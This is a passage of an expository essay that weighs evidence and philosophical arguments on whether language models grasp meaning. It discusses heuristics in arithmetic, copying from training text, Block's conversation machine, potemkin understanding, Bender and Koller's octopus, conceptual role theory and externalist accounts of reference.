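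Since either kind of mechanism can give right answers, finding neurons with simple patterns doesn't show which one a model has. A better test is whether an intermediate result has the same effect in every problem. In column addition, changing the units column's carry from 1 to 0 always lowers the answer by 10. If researchers could find a model's representation of the carry and produce this effect by changing it in many sums, including sums of unusual numbers, they would have strong evidence that the model uses the school algorithm. If the model uses a bag of heuristics, changing one group of neurons should affect only the sums that fit its pattern, and the errors should depend on which other groups are active.

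Mistakes can also help distinguish heuristics from a step-by-step algorithm. In the invented example, removing the neurons for multiples of 3 makes 122 and 142 equally likely errors. A program that skipped the carry would output 122 but never 142.

By these standards, the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied look more like collections of heuristics than exact algorithms. Removing the neurons for one pattern mostly affected calculations that fit that pattern, and the neurons responded inconsistently even to those calculations. But these findings apply to answers given in one step. A model that writes out its work can put a carry or a converted length into the text and use it in the next step, so it may follow an exact algorithm overall even if it computes each step with heuristics.

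## From these findings to a gap in meaning

Many people take the findings about copying and heuristics as evidence that language models don't understand language. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Language models reuse the wording and grammar of their training text more than people reuse what they have read and heard.
2. When a surface feature of a prompt points to one answer and its meaning points to another, models often follow the surface feature.
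3. A system that grasped meaning would do neither.
4. Language models therefore do not process meaning as people do.

The conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that models have no access to meaning, so that when a model recommends walking to the car wash, nothing inside it represents the car or where the car has to be. It could also mean that the model represents the fact that the car has to be at the car wash but doesn't use it reliably. Or it could mean only that models handle meaning differently from people. A model could then choose *drive* as often as people do and still make mistakes on errands that people find easy.

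The third premise is false as stated. Taken literally, the premises imply that models have no grasp of meaning, but people also repeat stock phrases and misread sentences, so the same reasoning would imply that people have no grasp of meaning either. A more plausible version is that a system that processed meaning as people do would copy about as much as they do and make mistakes in about the same places. With this version, the argument can only show that models don't process meaning as people do.

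### How much people repeat

In 1983, the linguists Andrew Pawley and Frances Syder argued that fluent speakers rely on a very large stock of memorized phrases and sentence frames. English grammar allows *my wish is to become your spouse*, but people say *I want to marry you*. The linguist Alison Wray calls a string of words formulaic if a speaker seems to retrieve it whole from memory instead of building it word by word.

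A person can use a stock phrase and mean it. A guest who says *I'm sorry for your loss* at a funeral is repeating familiar words, and one sign that the guest understands the phrase is that they don't use it on happy occasions. Counts of n-grams and templates can't provide this kind of evidence because they leave out the situation in which a phrase occurs.

The copying studies also don't directly test whether models reuse more than people do. For their human baselines, they compare human writing with the model's training text or the web, not with what the writer has read and heard. A phrase someone learned from a grandparent counts as new if it is missing from that text. Nobody has a full record of the language a person has encountered, so we don't know how much people copy from their own experience.

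Even the comparison researchers can make gives mixed results. Models' short word sequences have been more novel than people's in some cases and less novel in others, depending on the decoding method and the human text used for comparison. There is better evidence that chatbots' everyday answers overlap more with existing web text than people's writing does, and that a single model's grammar varies less than the grammar of many people taken together.

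### Whether copying excludes understanding

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation purely by copying. Its programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and outputs its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

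The machine would give a sensible reply to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disagrees. According to its abstract, the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

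Language models cannot work like Block's machine. He supposes that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences and that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful candidates for each. The number of conversations to store would then be

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Dolma, the training text of the early OLMo models, has about 3 × 10¹² tokens. A model that replies sensibly to new conversations must therefore do more than look up replies in that text, though it might still not work out what the conversations mean. Size is no objection to Block's argument, which only requires his machine to be logically possible.

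Block's machine shows that a system can copy sensible replies without understanding them, but not that copying excludes understanding. In another of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. His brilliant play isn't evidence that he is good or bad at chess. Similarly, if a chatbot's answer turns out to be an exact copy of a web page, we lose a reason to think the chatbot understood the question, but we don't gain a reason to think it didn't.

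### Whether people make the same mistakes

People sometimes follow surface features too. The psychologist Fernanda Ferreira and her colleagues argue that people often settle for a "good-enough" interpretation of a sentence without working out its full structure. In her experiments, some people took sentences like *The dog was bitten by the man* to mean that the dog bit the man, as usually happens. BERT made a similar mistake when it judged that *The doctor was paid by the actor* entails *The doctor paid the actor*.

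What people already believe affects their reasoning too. Many people accept the argument *All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers* because its conclusion is true. The flaw is obvious if we replace *roses* with *dogs*. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites a study in which Dasgupta and colleagues tested models on logic problems that were not in the models' training data. Larger models were more like people in letting a problem's content influence their formal reasoning.

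Models should therefore be compared with real people rather than with an ideal reader, and the comparison should cover which questions each gets wrong as well as how many. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 64 questions and both to be wrong on 4, so their results match on 68. A standard way to correct for such chance matches is

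consistency = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

with both kinds of match written as shares of all the questions.

| Mistakes they share, out of 20 each | Questions on which their results match | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 16 | 92 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. Two people don't make identical mistakes either, so the consistency between a model and a person means little until we know the consistency between two people.

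The earlier studies allow only rough comparisons of this kind. BERT's mistakes on HANS followed the heuristics and people's did not, which is good evidence that BERT in 2019 differed from people. The difference is less clear on CORE-100. People and models both did better when the hidden requirement held, and the best model matched the human raters overall. Researchers would need to compare answers item by item to find out whether people and models also struggled with the same scenarios, using people who had no part in selecting those scenarios.

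### Competence and performance

A system can know something and still fail to act on it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) calls what a system knows its *competence* and what it does its *performance*. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may be because they can't yet control their hands well.

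Firestone recommends that researchers put people and machines under similar constraints before concluding that they differ. For example, some image classifiers label certain patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle, which no person would do spontaneously. But the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from labels on that list, they picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict.

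A failure is much better evidence that a competence is missing when it remains after researchers have removed the likely obstacles. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words but never learned the grammar. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. Firestone argues that none of the usual constraints explains this failure.

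We can apply the same test to language models. Some models that missed the hidden requirements in CORE-100 did better when the prompt stated those requirements. This fits better with the view that models use meaning unreliably than with the view that they have no access to it. But removing an obstacle doesn't always help. GPT-4o could write out a correct table of letter substitutions for a cipher but still decoded almost every message wrongly.

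### Models that explain a concept and misapply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that failures like this show a difference between language models and people. In their account, exams work for people because human misunderstandings are few and regular, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule them out. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

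They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers all of them correctly but f ≠ f\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do.

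In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said they did not.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used definitions as an initial test of whether a model understood a concept, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct. They then measured how often the models misapplied the concepts they had defined correctly.

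| Task | Average "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, because the researchers rescaled it so that guessing would score 1.

They also asked models to write an example of a concept and, in a separate query, to judge whether the example fit. On average, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 still misapplied many concepts, so a model's answers can be consistent but wrong.

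These results are good evidence that these models, all released by early 2025, could define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. They are much weaker evidence that people don't fail in the same way. The study didn't measure how people perform on the same tasks. It gives examples of mistakes that the researchers judged nobody who understood the concept would make. But a student can define a Shakespearean sonnet correctly and then write a line with a syllable too many. If people often make mistakes like this, a correct definition isn't reliable evidence that a person understands the concept either.

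Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring correct answers to several classification questions before they credit a model with the concept. With this requirement, later performance was only modestly better. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time would pass this test only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

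Their second method looks for contradictions automatically. A model writes a question related to one it has answered correctly, answers it and then grades the answer. In one example, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that they are third cousins, but didn't agree with this when grading it. The answer was right, since the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people. Many people who know what a second cousin is would have to draw a family tree to check this. The contradiction shows that Claude made a mistake, but it doesn't show that people wouldn't make the same one.

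Researchers could test the claim about people directly by giving the same tasks to people who had just defined the concepts correctly. Until then, the results mainly support the view that models use what they know unreliably. GPT-4o could tell that its words didn't rhyme, so it had at least some grasp of the concept.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller argue for the stronger view that models have no access to meaning, and their argument doesn't depend on how often models copy or make mistakes. It has three premises:

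- The meaning of an expression is its relation to what speakers intend to convey with it, and these intentions are about things outside language.
- The training data of a language model contains only expressions.
- Expressions alone do not contain enough information to learn how they relate to anything outside language.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns from statistical patterns how one islander, B, tends to reply to the other, A. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

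The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's catapult turned out. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts and ropes are, so it can only send a general compliment that B has used before. A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't help, because helping would require connecting words to real objects.

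Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In 2019 they described the bear attack to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, so this test no longer supports the prediction.

Bender and Koller considered whether a system could keep giving sensible replies without learning meaning. They argued that the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people constantly have new things to say. But memorizing replies is not the only alternative to learning meaning as they define it. Models write sentences that are not in their training text, and they can learn procedures that work on new problems.

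The other part of the argument would hold even if a model's replies were perfect. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. Asking this model to run a program would be unfair, which Bender and Koller say is their point. The training data lacks the link between a program and its effects, just as text lacks the link between the word *dog* and dogs.

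They accept that other data could supply part of this link. GitHub also contains unit tests, which specify what code should output for a given input. A learner designed to recognize and interpret these tests could conceivably learn what Java means. They also say their argument does not apply to models trained on datasets that label how the meanings of two texts are related.

Bender and Koller's argument applies most directly to a base model that has learned from text alone. Chatbots also learn from instruction and preference data, and often from images. Bender and Koller themselves say such data might teach a model some aspects of meaning.

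### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the premise that meaning depends on a link to something outside language. The word *justice* doesn't refer to any object, and *perpetual motion machine* can't refer to anything that exists, but we understand both. Even *postage stamp* is hard to explain by pointing, because a country could have stamps made of clear glass or stamps too small to see. Something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

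According to *conceptual role theory*, the meaning of a word lies largely in relations like these. A model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has learned part of what *stamp* means. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal such relations because human concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements, which gravity produces.

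That comparison also shows how the inference can fail. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits, it predicted the planets' positions accurately, but they could not recover the law of gravity from it. A language model might likewise predict text well without learning the concepts that produced it. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the question is empirical, and think the evidence so far is promising but partial. They cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered much of how colours relate to each other.

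The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example is a problem for any theory that explains meaning only by relations between concepts. Twin Earth is a planet like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, both populations connect the word *water* with rain, rivers and drinking in the same way. Yet the word refers to a different liquid on each planet, as Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. What a word refers to must therefore depend on more than its relations to other words.

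Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role. They agree that the octopus is missing something, such as what a coconut looks like. But the word "water" had meaning for people before they knew its chemical formula, even though they lacked that part of the concept. On this view, meaning is a matter of degree, and a text-only model can have some of it.

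### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen defend models differently. They accept that meaningful language has to refer to things, but deny that a speaker needs any contact with those things. They imagine that some ants happen to trace the words *Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete* in the sand. They also imagine a student, Luke, who has just read this sentence in a short article and texts it to you.

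The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so it can't be what connects the name to Peano. The connection comes from the history of the name, which speakers have passed on to one another since people first used it for him. Philosophers call this view *externalism* because it holds that something outside the speaker's mind determines what a word refers to.

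A model that trains on the article receives the name with the same history, so its training text is more than form, even if the model can't know where the words come from. Copying the name *Peano* from text about Peano is therefore part of what could make the model's own use of the name refer to him.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Luke's words refer because he belongs to a community that uses the name for Peano, and it's unclear whether a model belongs to one. They mention an alternative view, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, that models' words refer even though models are not members of our speech communities.

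Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a speaker can only borrow a name by intending to use it as others do. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who learns the name *Napoleon* from people who use it for the emperor, but decides to use it for a pet aardvark. Intentions also determine which sense of *bat* a speaker means in *A bat is stuck in the window*. If someone says this after mistaking a cricket bat for an animal, most people would judge the statement false, even though a cricket bat is stuck there.

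They argue that models lack such intentions, partly because developers train them only to predict tokens. They also claim that a model encodes *bat* as the same list of numbers whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment. That is true only at the model's first step. Each later layer updates the numbers for a token using the tokens before it, so the representation of *bat* after *cricket* can differ from its representation after *vampire*. But separate representations wouldn't prove that the model intends to convey either sense, so the main objection remains.

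Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, since small children refer to things successfully without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether a model can have even this kind of intention, because that depends on whether intending requires something else, such as consciousness or goals of one's own.

### What experiments can change

These positions differ in whether any experiment could count against them.

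| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models process meaning differently from people | Models and people make the same mistakes as consistently as two people do |
| Models have access to meaning but use it unreliably | Models act on a requirement whenever they represent it, or fail even when the prompt makes it explicit |
| Meaning is conceptual role, and models have some of it | The relations between a model's internal states do not match those between human concepts |
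| A model trained only on text will fail practical tests | A model trained only on text passes them reliably |
| Text alone cannot teach meaning, because meaning is a link to intentions about the world | No test result, as long as we keep this definition |
| Models' words refer because of the words' history | No finding about the model's internal computation |
| Models' words are meaningless because models have no intentions | Evidence of intentions, if people first agree on what would count as one |

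Experiments on copying are relevant to few of these positions. They can rule out that a model looks up every answer, but they can't show whether a reused phrase means anything. Experiments on heuristics provide more evidence about whether models use meaning reliably and whether they make the same mistakes as people.

Bender and Koller's discussion of machine translation shows how a definition can keep evidence from counting against a position. They consider systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it would instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If so, no level of translation accuracy could refute their claim about meaning.

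Externalists also set aside much of the evidence, for a different reason. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that a speaker's internal computation does not determine what the speaker's words are about. If they are right, studying a model's neurons can't show whether its words refer. Piantadosi and Hill argue the opposite, that the only way to find out what a model means is to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

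According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The book also describes Ellie Pavlick's argument that whether such a model understands language is an empirical question, and that researchers should study whether models' representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide.

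Suppose researchers found a state inside a chatbot that tracks where the user's car is, and showed that changing this state switches the answer from *drive* to *walk*. That would be strong evidence that the chatbot does more than associate short distances with walking. For Piantadosi and Hill, the state would be part of what the word *car* means to the chatbot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this result and still call the chatbot's answer meaningless, because the chatbot doesn't intend to tell the user anything.
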